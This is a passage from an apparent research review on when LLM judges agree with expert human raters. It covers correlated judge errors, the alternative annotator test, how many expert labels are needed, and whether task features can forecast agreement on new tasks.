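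The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it no longer applies when a developer retrains the system or its users start asking other things. It also applies to the average over all trusted items, so a judge could meet the target overall while failing badly on one topic. And it covers agreement with whoever labelled the sample, who in these tests were people stating preferences, not specialists checking facts. A developer who wants a guarantee about experts needs expert labels to set the cut-off, so the guarantee can't predict agreement with experts before those labels are collected.

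### Judges that make the same mistakes

Agreement among judges would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong on about 2 items in 100,000. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judge models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items and all right on 290, so they were wrong on 15% of the items where they were either all right or all wrong. About half of the shared mistakes involved the label "contradiction", which the judges used too often.

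The effective number of judges describes how much independent evidence a panel provides. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r,

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The nine judges' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that equivalent number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

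Other panels have done somewhat better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of its comparisons between systems, an analysis that treated the judges as independent found a significant winner, while one that allowed for shared errors did not. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared a panel of 32 judges with the spread of labels that people gave on three tasks. The panel was worth between 2.3 and 6.5 people, depending on the task and the measure. By the stricter measure, the 32 judges provided at least 94% of what an unlimited number of similar judges could. Choosing more varied judges helped more than adding judges. Replacing one or two judges in panels of five or seven raised the effective number by 25% to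 56% and improved accuracy slightly.

Better models don't seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. This happened more often for models from the same developer, and also for more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues likewise found more dependence among highly accurate frontier judges, even those from different providers. Accurate models make fewer errors, so their consensus may still be right more often, but they will agree on a larger share of the errors that remain. A threshold like 0.5, which Ahmed and colleagues based on models from 2024, is therefore risky to apply to models from 2026.

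Confidence doesn't reliably expose shared errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated nearly all the errors that a cheap automatic judge had made with high confidence, even when set to reason at length. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading of the criteria, unwritten conventions and a reluctance to award top marks. A developer who trusted only confident, unanimous verdicts would have accepted most of these errors.

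Comparing judges can still expose a faulty one. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran a series of checks on five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They found that some coaching replies had been cut short, and that one judge repeatedly flagged invented facts that no other judge found. Two judges resembled the leading commercial ones on six of seven measures. But no dental hygienist had graded the replies, and DeShong and colleagues say that only independent expert grading, their proposed last step, can show whether the judges agree with expert judgment.

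Disagreement among models can also help a developer decide which items experts should label. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six models applied an early codebook to 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. A model then rewrote the codebook using experts' labels and explanations for some of the most disputed remarks. With the new codebook, models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with a codebook the experts had revised by hand over six months. This method improves a codebook efficiently, but it can't measure how often models agree with experts. Experts who see only disputed items never see the errors that all the models share, so estimating agreement requires a random sample.

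### Comparing a judge with three experts

Once a few experts have labelled a random sample, the developer has to decide whether the judge's agreement with them is good enough. A fixed standard such as 80% is too easy for some tasks and impossible for others. Calderon and colleagues therefore compare the judge with the experts themselves. Their alternative annotator test needs at least three experts and has four steps:

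1. Leave one expert out. The labels of the remaining experts become the standard.
2. On each item, compare the judge and the absent expert with that standard. Suppose three experts score an answer 7, 5 and 4, and the judge gives it 5. With the first expert left out, the others average 4.5. The judge is 0.5 points away and the absent expert is 2.5 points away, so the judge wins this item.
3. Apply a tolerance. Calculate the share of items on which the judge was at least as close as the absent expert, and the share on which the expert was at least as close as the judge. Subtract the tolerance from the expert's share, because the judge is so much cheaper, and test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what is left.
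4. Repeat this for every expert and count the wins. If the judge beats at least half of them, it passes. (A statistical correction allows for the repeated testing.)

Calderon and colleagues recommend a tolerance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. This tolerance means a judge can pass while being measurably worse than an expert. For example, suppose the expert is at least as close as the judge to the other annotators' labels on 80% of items, and the judge is at least as close as the expert on 65%. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a large enough sample, the judge would still win. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the tolerance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05, so readers need to know which tolerance the researchers used.

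*LEXam* tested its LLM judge against three experts with Swiss law degrees, with no margin in the judge's favor. The experts separately scored 50 randomly drawn exam answers from 0 to 10. The judge was a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, and each answer received the lowest of the three models' scores. Each expert was left out in turn, and the judge's scores and the left-out expert's were compared with those of the other two experts. The judge came closer than the left-out expert on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, a statistically significant win over each expert.

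This is good evidence that the panel can replace one more expert of the same kind on these exams, but it doesn't show that the panel's scores were correct. The experts' scores differed by almost two points on average, so a grader who is off by a point and a half can still compare well with them. The panel had model answers by law professors and a grading prompt that two legally trained researchers had refined, so another judge or prompt might not do as well. The researchers tried several judges on the same 50 answers, which may make the chosen panel look slightly better than it is.

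When experts disagree a lot, a judge can beat an expert in this kind of comparison by giving every answer the average score. Suppose each expert's score is the true quality plus random noise. That judge's errors are as large as the variation in true quality, while an expert's are as large as the noise. If noise varies more than quality, which happens when two experts' scores correlate at less than 0.5, the constant judge will usually be closer. The three lawyers' scores correlated at 0.70, so this can't explain *LEXam*'s result.

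Something similar happened in one of Calderon and colleagues' own tests. Experts rating whether summaries were consistent with the original article gave the top score 89% of the time, while most models gave it about 30% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly top scores. On 87% of items, its scores were at least as close to the other experts' scores as an expert's were, compared with about 45% for the other models. Yet across all four qualities the experts rated, its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare scores more weight. They also recommend reporting how well the experts agreed, because otherwise researchers could get almost any judge to pass by comparing it with careless people.

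They also recommend testing each question separately. In one dataset, annotators rated five features of skin lesions in photographs. Every model passed the test on colour features, such as the number of colours, but struggled with the lesion's shape. The photographs and annotators were the same for every feature, so applying the result for one question to another can mislead a developer even within the same task.

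The original test works poorly when many people label a few items each. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used 288 annotators who rated ten pairs each, far too few to compare the judge with any one of them, so it had to rely on an overall average. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version for such cases. It repeatedly replaces one randomly chosen human label per item with the model's label, and the model passes if this raises disagreement by no more than about 10%.

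They ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each model used the prompt that suited it best. The outcome depended mainly on the dataset. This supports the idea, shared by all five feature-based views, that something about the task matters, but it also means that a judge's success on one dataset is a poor reason to skip the test on another.

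### How many expert labels to buy

Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough for their test, close to the number that Calderon and colleagues ask for. That will do for a yes-or-no decision about replacing a person, but estimating the level of agreement takes more. If a judge agrees with an expert on a share p of n randomly chosen items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

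At 80% agreement, this gives the following margins:

| Expert labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |
| 1,600 | ±2 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. At the 6.3 minutes that Popov and colleagues' linguists typically spent on a segment, one expert would need about 10.5 hours for 100 labels and 42 hours for 400. The alternative annotator test requires three experts, which triples the total time.

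For many purposes, 100 labels are enough. If a judge scores 80%, give or take 8 points, a developer who needs 95% can rule it out. But the developer can't tell from that result whether the judge is better than one that scored 76%, and can tell little about whether it has reached an expert ceiling of 85%.

The same expert labels can also correct the judge's totals. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often a system's answers are wrong, and the judge flags 15% of 10,000 answers. Experts check 200 of them and find 24% wrong, while the judge flags 16% of the same 200. The judge's rate is about 8 points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 15 + 8 = 23%. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. If the judge and experts disagreed on 24 of the 200 answers, the margin of error is about ±4.7 points, compared with ±5.9 for the 200 expert labels alone. The 10,000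 cheap labels add as much precision as about 110 more expert labels would.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more out of a small sample of expert labels by estimating the judge's error rates. They use the expert-labelled items to find a plausible range for the share of bad answers the judge catches and another for the share of good answers it wrongly flags. They then look for the failure rate that best fits both the expert and judge labels while keeping the judge's error rates inside those ranges. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with several alternatives. Applying the method separately to items on which the judge was more and less confident lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when expert labels were scarce. The method introduces some bias to make the estimates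 steadier.

Corrections like these make a mediocre judge useful for measuring systems, because the developer only needs to know how large the judge's errors are. They don't fix individual labels, so they don't help a developer who trains a model on those labels.

### What a small sample misses

If a judge approves a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100 cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such case. An expert who finds none can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 labels with no bad cases, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. In medicine or law, errors this rare could matter more than the overall level of agreement. Experts can find them more efficiently by checking the kinds of request where a mistake would do the most harm, but they then need to weight those labels or keep them separate from the random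 sample.

An average can also hide topics on which the judge agrees with experts less often. If 400 labels cover ten topics equally, each topic has 40 labels and a margin of error of about ±12 points. The judge might agree with experts on 85% of answers about contracts and 65% about tax, and the developer could easily miss the difference.

A measurement of agreement also goes out of date when training changes the errors a system makes, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Repeating the measurement after each change can address this, but small samples reveal only large changes in agreement. With 100 labels before and 100 after, the margin of error on the difference is about ±12 points, so a fall from 80% to 70% could be due to chance. With 400 labels each time, the margin is about ±6 points.

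A sample of expert labels, however large, can't reveal a mistake that the experts also make. The only real protection is to give the experts more time and access to sources, which makes each label more expensive.

Cost is the main argument for still trying to predict agreement from task features. A company that evaluates one medical chatbot can afford a few hundred expert labels, but one whose assistant answers questions in hundreds of fields can't easily find three experts for each. Calderon and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest testing a representative sample of fields. To choose that sample or extend its results to other fields, a developer would need to know which shared features indicate that a judge will agree with experts about equally well in two fields.

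## Whether task features predict agreement on new tasks

A developer who wants to extend results from ten fields to an eleventh needs a rule that works on tasks that weren't used to build it. Most of the evidence about the five features comes from explaining agreement that researchers had already measured, so it only weakly supports such a rule. Studies that cover many tasks are the best place to look for a rule that might hold more widely.

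### Twenty datasets and eleven models

Bavaresco and colleagues' JUDGE-BENCH (unrelated to Tan and colleagues' *JudgeBench*) combines 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. It covers translations, summaries, chat replies, reasoning and potentially unsafe conversations, and includes LLMBar. In 2024, they gave 11 models the original annotators' instructions, where these were available, and compared the models' judgments with people's. They measured agreement with kappa for categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", and with Spearman's coefficient for graded ratings.

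Where several people had rated each item, the researchers also estimated an upper bound for the models, which was the average agreement between one person's ratings and everyone's combined rating. Eight sets of graded ratings have such a bound:

| What people rated | GPT-4o's correlation with people | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Replies in written everyday dialogues | 0.69 | 0.79 |
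| Replies in telephone conversations | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Chinese–English translations, 2020 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Replies in chats about given facts (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Replies in chats with assigned personalities (Persona Chat) | 0.22 | 0.61 |

People agreed about equally well on the recipes and on Persona Chat, but GPT-4o matched them far better on the recipes. Across all eight rows the two columns correlate at 0.62, so human agreement carries some information, but with so few datasets the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.92. Bavaresco and colleagues also conclude that the bound doesn't fully account for the variation. The bound is rough because each person's ratings are part of the combined rating, and because a model whose judgments are less noisy than one person's can exceed it.

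The five features probably would not have predicted the contrast between recipes and Persona Chat. Neither task needs a degree, and both ask about visible qualities such as whether the text reads well. GPT-4o's correlations for the six recipe qualities that people rated were all close to 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Someone applying the visible-quality view might instead have expected it to do well on a recipe's grammar and badly on whether the recipe would succeed.

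Which quality people rated mattered more in other datasets, but its effect differed between models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best at judging how plausible a reply was and how wordy a recipe was, while two Mixtral models did best at judging coherence and consistency. All the models did poorly at judging how engaging a chat reply was.

The most quoted result from JUDGE-BENCH is that every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features, as models do, but they call this speculative. The comparison also confounds the kind of rater with the kind of task. Non-experts rated the everyday dialogues, telephone conversations and news summaries, while experts rated all the translations, both kinds of chat and GPT-3's reasoning. GPT-4o's correlations on those ten expert-rated sets range from 0.17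 to 0.82. On one set of safety judgments, where both groups labeled the same conversations, GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with experts and −0.22 with non-experts. These values are nearly the same, but agreement this far below chance makes the set a poor test.

### Thirty-seven social science tasks

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) tested 13 models on tasks from across the social sciences. For 17 labelling tasks, the kappa between the best model and the dataset's own labels ranged from 0.04 for empathy in online mental health conversations to 0.65 for the emotion in a tweet.

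Academic field didn't predict how well a task's labels would agree with expert judgment. In psychology, the best F1 was 71% for emotion but 36% for empathy, and in political science it was 77% for spotting misinformation but 32% for classifying implicit hate speech. Agreement also varied widely within medicine, where judge models' correlations with experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*.

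Ziems and colleagues argue more specifically that models did well where labels have an objective answer or an everyday meaning, and badly where experts had defined the labels in their own subtle scheme. This fits the results for emotion and empathy. But humour is also an everyday idea, and the best kappa for it was only 0.23.

They also attribute some of the difficulty to complicated sets of labels. Their F1 scores fit this explanation better than their kappas do, partly because guessing earns a lower F1 as the number of labels grows. The best kappas average 0.24 on the six tasks with two labels and 0.42 on the ten tasks with three to seven, so a developer who expected better chance-corrected agreement on tasks with fewer labels would have been wrong about these tasks.

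Some of the disagreement also came from errors in the datasets. The emotion labels didn't come from experts, and when the researchers looked at 50 tweets where every model disagreed with the dataset's label, they judged the label wrong on at least 18.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, covered more tasks but measured how often the labels led to wrong statistical conclusions. They had 18 models redo 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies, then used the labels to test hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are further right on economics than Labour ones. Even with the most capable models, the conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses.

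Task characteristics accounted for 21% of the variance that the researchers' analysis could explain, which is less than 21% of the total variance. The model's labelling accuracy accounted for 8% of the explained variance, and the prompt for under 1%. This is some of the best evidence that differences between tasks matter beyond the choice of model. Human agreement, which looked informative in JUDGE-BENCH, had no correlation with the risk of a wrong conclusion.

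A task can also look easy when measured by risk and hard when measured by agreement. Baumann and colleagues found a risk as low as 5% for humour and above 65% for some attempts at classifying ideology. Ziems and colleagues' best kappa for humour was lower than for either of their two ideology tasks (0.40 and 0.51). The models and some of the datasets differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But a rule that predicts agreement wouldn't necessarily predict whether the labels are good enough for a particular use.

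### Volunteers and students

Researchers have compared cheap human labels with expert ones for much longer, and on many more tasks. Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017), in *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, reviewed 63 studies in which volunteers did ecological fieldwork that professionals had also done, such as identifying species or measuring nitrogen in water. The studies contain 1,363 comparisons. Percent agreement was at least 80% in 55% of the 525 comparisons that used it, and the correlation was at least 0.5 in 51% of the 81 that used that measure. Yet 73% of the abstracts described the volunteers' data favourably. Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing data quality in citizen science*, are more optimistic, and credit the methods that successful projects use to check and correct their data.

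Aceves-Bueno and colleagues then fitted a regression to find out which features of a project went with higher percent agreement:

| Feature | Estimated effect on percent agreement |
|---|---|
| Volunteers have an economic or health stake in the result | +68 points |
| Site is at sea instead of in fresh water | +54 points |
| Site is on land instead of in fresh water | +45 points |
| Volunteers received training | +22 points |
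| Volunteers took part for seven months to a year | +19 points |
| Volunteers took part repeatedly instead of once | −13 points |

Together with group size and specialised knowledge, these features explained about 20% of the variance, after an adjustment for the number of features. The researchers didn't test the regression on projects they had left out, which matters because it can predict impossible levels of agreement. Its baseline is 75% for a large group of untrained volunteers with a stake in the result, who work once at a freshwater site. If the volunteers are trained and the site is at sea, the prediction is 75 + 22 + 54 = 151%. Presumably few projects in the data combined all these features, so the data didn't keep the estimates from adding up to more than 100%.

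Only 27 of the studies reported percent agreement, and comparisons within a study often share volunteers, a site and a training session. So for a feature such as training, the number of independent cases is closer to 27 than to 525.

In schools and universities, the cheap raters are students who mark one another's work. *Peer assessment in the digital age* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) combined studies published since 1999 and found an average correlation of 0.63 between students' and teachers' ratings. The correlation was higher under nine conditions, but only three of them concern the work itself: the subject wasn't medical, the course was at graduate level, and students had worked alone instead of in groups. The knowledge view would predict the lower correlation for medical subjects. The other six are arrangements a teacher could change, such as having students write comments as well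 as scores, or letting them help write the marking criteria.

In fieldwork too, organisers control training and the choice of volunteers. This gives them ways to try to raise agreement, but it makes agreement harder to predict from a task description, because two teams could give the same task to very different raters in very different conditions.

### Overlapping features and late explanations

The five features tend to occur together. Judging advice about drug doses takes training, and checking it is slow, and a wrong dose looks much like a right one. Judging whether a joke is funny takes no training but depends on taste. If cheap labels match experts less well on one of these tasks, the result can't show which feature was responsible. When two features correlate at 0.9 across tasks, the uncertainty about the effect of either one is

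1 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3

times what it would be if they were unrelated, and a researcher needs about five times as many tasks to make up for it.

A forecast can be accurate despite this overlap as long as new tasks resemble old ones, but it fails on a task that doesn't follow the pattern. For example, a program in an obscure language takes specialist knowledge to read, but if it crashes as soon as it starts, anyone can see that it doesn't work.

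Researchers can separate the effects of task features by changing the rating question and keeping everything else fixed. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five judge models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture on several rubrics. For answer quality, the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, or 88% of the correlation among people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 0.21 and 0.24, or 58% and 66% of the human level. Disagreement among people therefore doesn't fully explain why the judges agreed less with them on the subjective rubrics. This is much better evidence about subjectivity than a comparison of unrelated datasets, although with only a few rubrics, other differences between them could also explain the result.

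Researchers also often describe a task's features after they know the results. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues recorded whether each study's authors had called the task difficult, but authors who have just watched volunteers fail are more likely to say so. Suppose 20 tasks are equally hard, and volunteers happen to do well on ten and badly on ten. If the authors call six of the bad ten difficult and only two of the good ten, difficulty will seem to predict agreement, although nobody could have used it beforehand. (Difficulty doesn't appear in the final regression.)

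### The same task with a different judge

Even a feature that someone has measured carefully may describe a task and a rater together. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports how two small judge models' scores correlated with human ratings in five kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
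| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |

A forecast based on Llama 3 8B would have ranked mathematics last, but it was Qwen2.5 7B's second-best subject, so no single forecast for mathematics could be right for both models. Repeating the test with the same model wouldn't have revealed the problem. Llama 3 8B gave the same score on all three attempts 97% of the time, more often than Qwen2.5 7B did, but agreed with people less overall.

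Which of two larger models scores higher can also depend on the task. In tests by Ziems and colleagues, Google's FLAN-UL2 had an F1 of 77% on misinformation, compared with 27% for GPT-4. On identifying a writer's stance, GPT-4 had 76% and FLAN-UL2 had 48%.

Most of the five features depend on the rater as well as the task. The knowledge needed to spot an error matters only if the rater lacks it. Whether an error is plausible and whether a check is easy also depend on the rater. A forecaster would therefore have to rate these features separately for crowd workers and for each judge model, and rate them again when a new model came out. Subjectivity is closer to a property of the task alone, but it also depends on the codebook.

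### Scales, options and prompts

JUDGE-BENCH includes translations from the 2020 and 2023 WMT conferences. GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores was lower for the 2023 set, falling from 0.63 to 0.22 for English–German and from 0.54 to 0.17 for Chinese–English, even though a one-line description of the task would be the same in both years. The 2020 raters were professional translators who scored from 0 to 6, while the 2023 raters were professionals or semi-professionals who moved a slider from 0 to 100. The texts and translation systems also differed, so the scale may explain only part of the drop.

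Some of the effect of a scale is pure arithmetic. Suppose two raters' impressions of quality correlate at 0.8 and follow a bell curve. If they give fine-grained scores, their scores will correlate at about 0.8. If they must answer "good" or "bad" instead, and each calls half of the outputs good, their kappa will be

(2/π) × arcsin(0.8) ≈ 0.59

If each rater calls only the worst tenth "bad", kappa is about 0.51, even though the raters perceive the same quality in all three cases. Someone comparing a task that has scores with one that has yes-or-no labels could easily mistake this difference in agreement for an effect of the task.

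The answer options matter too. The safety datasets on which GPT-4o did worse than chance let raters answer "unsure", and models chose "unsure" or "unsafe" where people chose "safe". On a set of medical questions, GPT-4o gave a usable label only 35% of the time because it often offered help or explanations instead. The researchers replaced the missing labels with random ones, which pulls kappa towards zero. Missing labels can't fully explain the low agreement, since Llama 3.1 70B gave usable labels 96% of the time and still had a kappa of −0.03.

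Changing the prompt can shift agreement as much as some supposed task features do. On the 2023 English–German translations, Llama 3.1 8B's correlation with human judgments was 0.08 with the original instructions, 0.19 when the prompt included four scored examples, and 0.01 on average with paraphrased instructions. Bavaresco and colleagues tried these prompt changes on datasets that models struggled with, and no kind of prompt helped consistently, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which version to use.

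### Five features fitted to ten tasks

Suppose a researcher rates ten tasks, perhaps the ten software tasks from Ahmed and colleagues, on all five features and fits a linear regression that predicts agreement. R² is the share of the variation in agreement that the regression explains. If the features are worthless, five columns of random numbers in effect, the average R² with n tasks is

5 / (n − 1)

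In a linear regression on ten tasks, five features unrelated to agreement will still produce an average R² of 0.56. They will explain more than 80% of the variation in agreement about one time in seven, and R² has to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Predictions for new tasks fare even worse, because the regression has fitted itself to the accidents of the old ones. If the features roughly follow a bell curve, the regression beats simply guessing the average only when the features truly explain more than

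5 / (n − 2)

of the variation. These are the values for the numbers of tasks in several studies:

| Tasks | Average R² from five worthless features | True share needed to beat guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Ahmed and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 14 (Nakamura and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 17 (Ziems and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 37 (Baumann and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

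With ten tasks, predictions based on the five features would be worse than predictions made without them, even if the features truly explained half of the variation in agreement. Methods such as giving all five features equal weight, instead of estimating the weights, can reduce the error, but only if someone already knows whether each feature raises or lowers agreement.

Even a single predictor is hard to assess in a small sample. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models looked for six kinds of synchronised behaviour, such as marching, in descriptions of rituals. The models tended to do better on the kinds that human coders agreed on more, with a correlation of 0.61. With only six points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.95.

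### A fair test

No published study appears to have used task descriptions to predict how well judge models would agree with experts on held-out tasks. The advice is still to check agreement on each new task, as Imamovic and colleagues recommend for specialised and subjective annotation.

The closest study is *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, in which Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) forecast how well GPT-4 and GPT-4o would score on benchmarks. They collected 2,290 scores from published papers. For each score, a language model described the task and the researchers' testing method, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. GPT-5 then used the description to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

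For scores published in 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for guessing the average score every time. The papers reporting those scores came out after GPT-5's training data ends, and its predictions were about as accurate for them as for older papers, so its accuracy probably didn't come only from memorized results. Seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same kind of description. They were off by 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 for guessing the average.

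So a task description does contain information about how a model will perform on the task. That doesn't mean it contains as much information about agreement with experts, which also depends on how experts behave. But the same method could test the five features:

1. Choose at least 50 tasks from many fields by a rule fixed in advance, with no more than two or three from any one dataset.
2. Describe each task, including the codebook, the scale, what the raters can look up and who the cheap raters are. Leave out names and results.
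3. Have several people rate the five features from the descriptions without knowing anything about agreement. For plausible errors, they may also need to see some outputs, and the researchers should report those forecasts separately.
4. Collect cheap labels on every task from the same judge models and the same kind of crowd workers. Have at least two experts label each task, so that the researchers can also measure the expert ceiling.
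5. Hold out whole fields, fit the rule to the other tasks, and publish the forecasts before anyone collects expert labels for the held-out tasks.
6. Compare the errors of these forecasts with those from guessing the average of the earlier tasks, and with those from measuring agreement on a small sample of expert labels.

The feature ratings could be too unreliable to use in forecasts. If the people in step 3 can't agree on how subjective a task is, their ratings are mostly noise. By the formula for the expert ceiling, a feature whose average rating has a reliability of 0.5 should correlate with agreement at no more than √0.5 ≈ 0.71, even if the feature completely determines agreement.

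The test also needs enough held-out tasks. Park and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's forecast beat the average more often than chance. By that standard, a forecast must be closer than the average on at least 15 of 20 tasks, or 32 of 50, for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

The comparison with a small expert sample is the most demanding. Suppose raw agreement averages 80% across tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly in line with the range of 66% to 96% in the healthcare review. A random sample of n expert labels estimates one task's agreement with a variance of about 0.16/n, so it is possible to work out how many labels would be as accurate as a given forecast:

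| Method | Typical error | Expert labels with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average | 10 points | 16 |
| Features that explain 20% of the variation | 8.9 points | 20 |
| Features that explain 50% | 7.1 points | 32 |
| Features that explain 80% | 4.5 points | 80 |

If features explain 20% of the variation on new tasks, as they did in the citizen-science regression's own data, rating a task on them saves a developer about four expert labels. For 2025, GPT-5's forecasts of benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the actual scores, which means they explained at most 38% of the variation. A forecast that good would be as informative as about 26 expert labels, ten more than guessing the average. That would save 3,000 labels across 300 fields.
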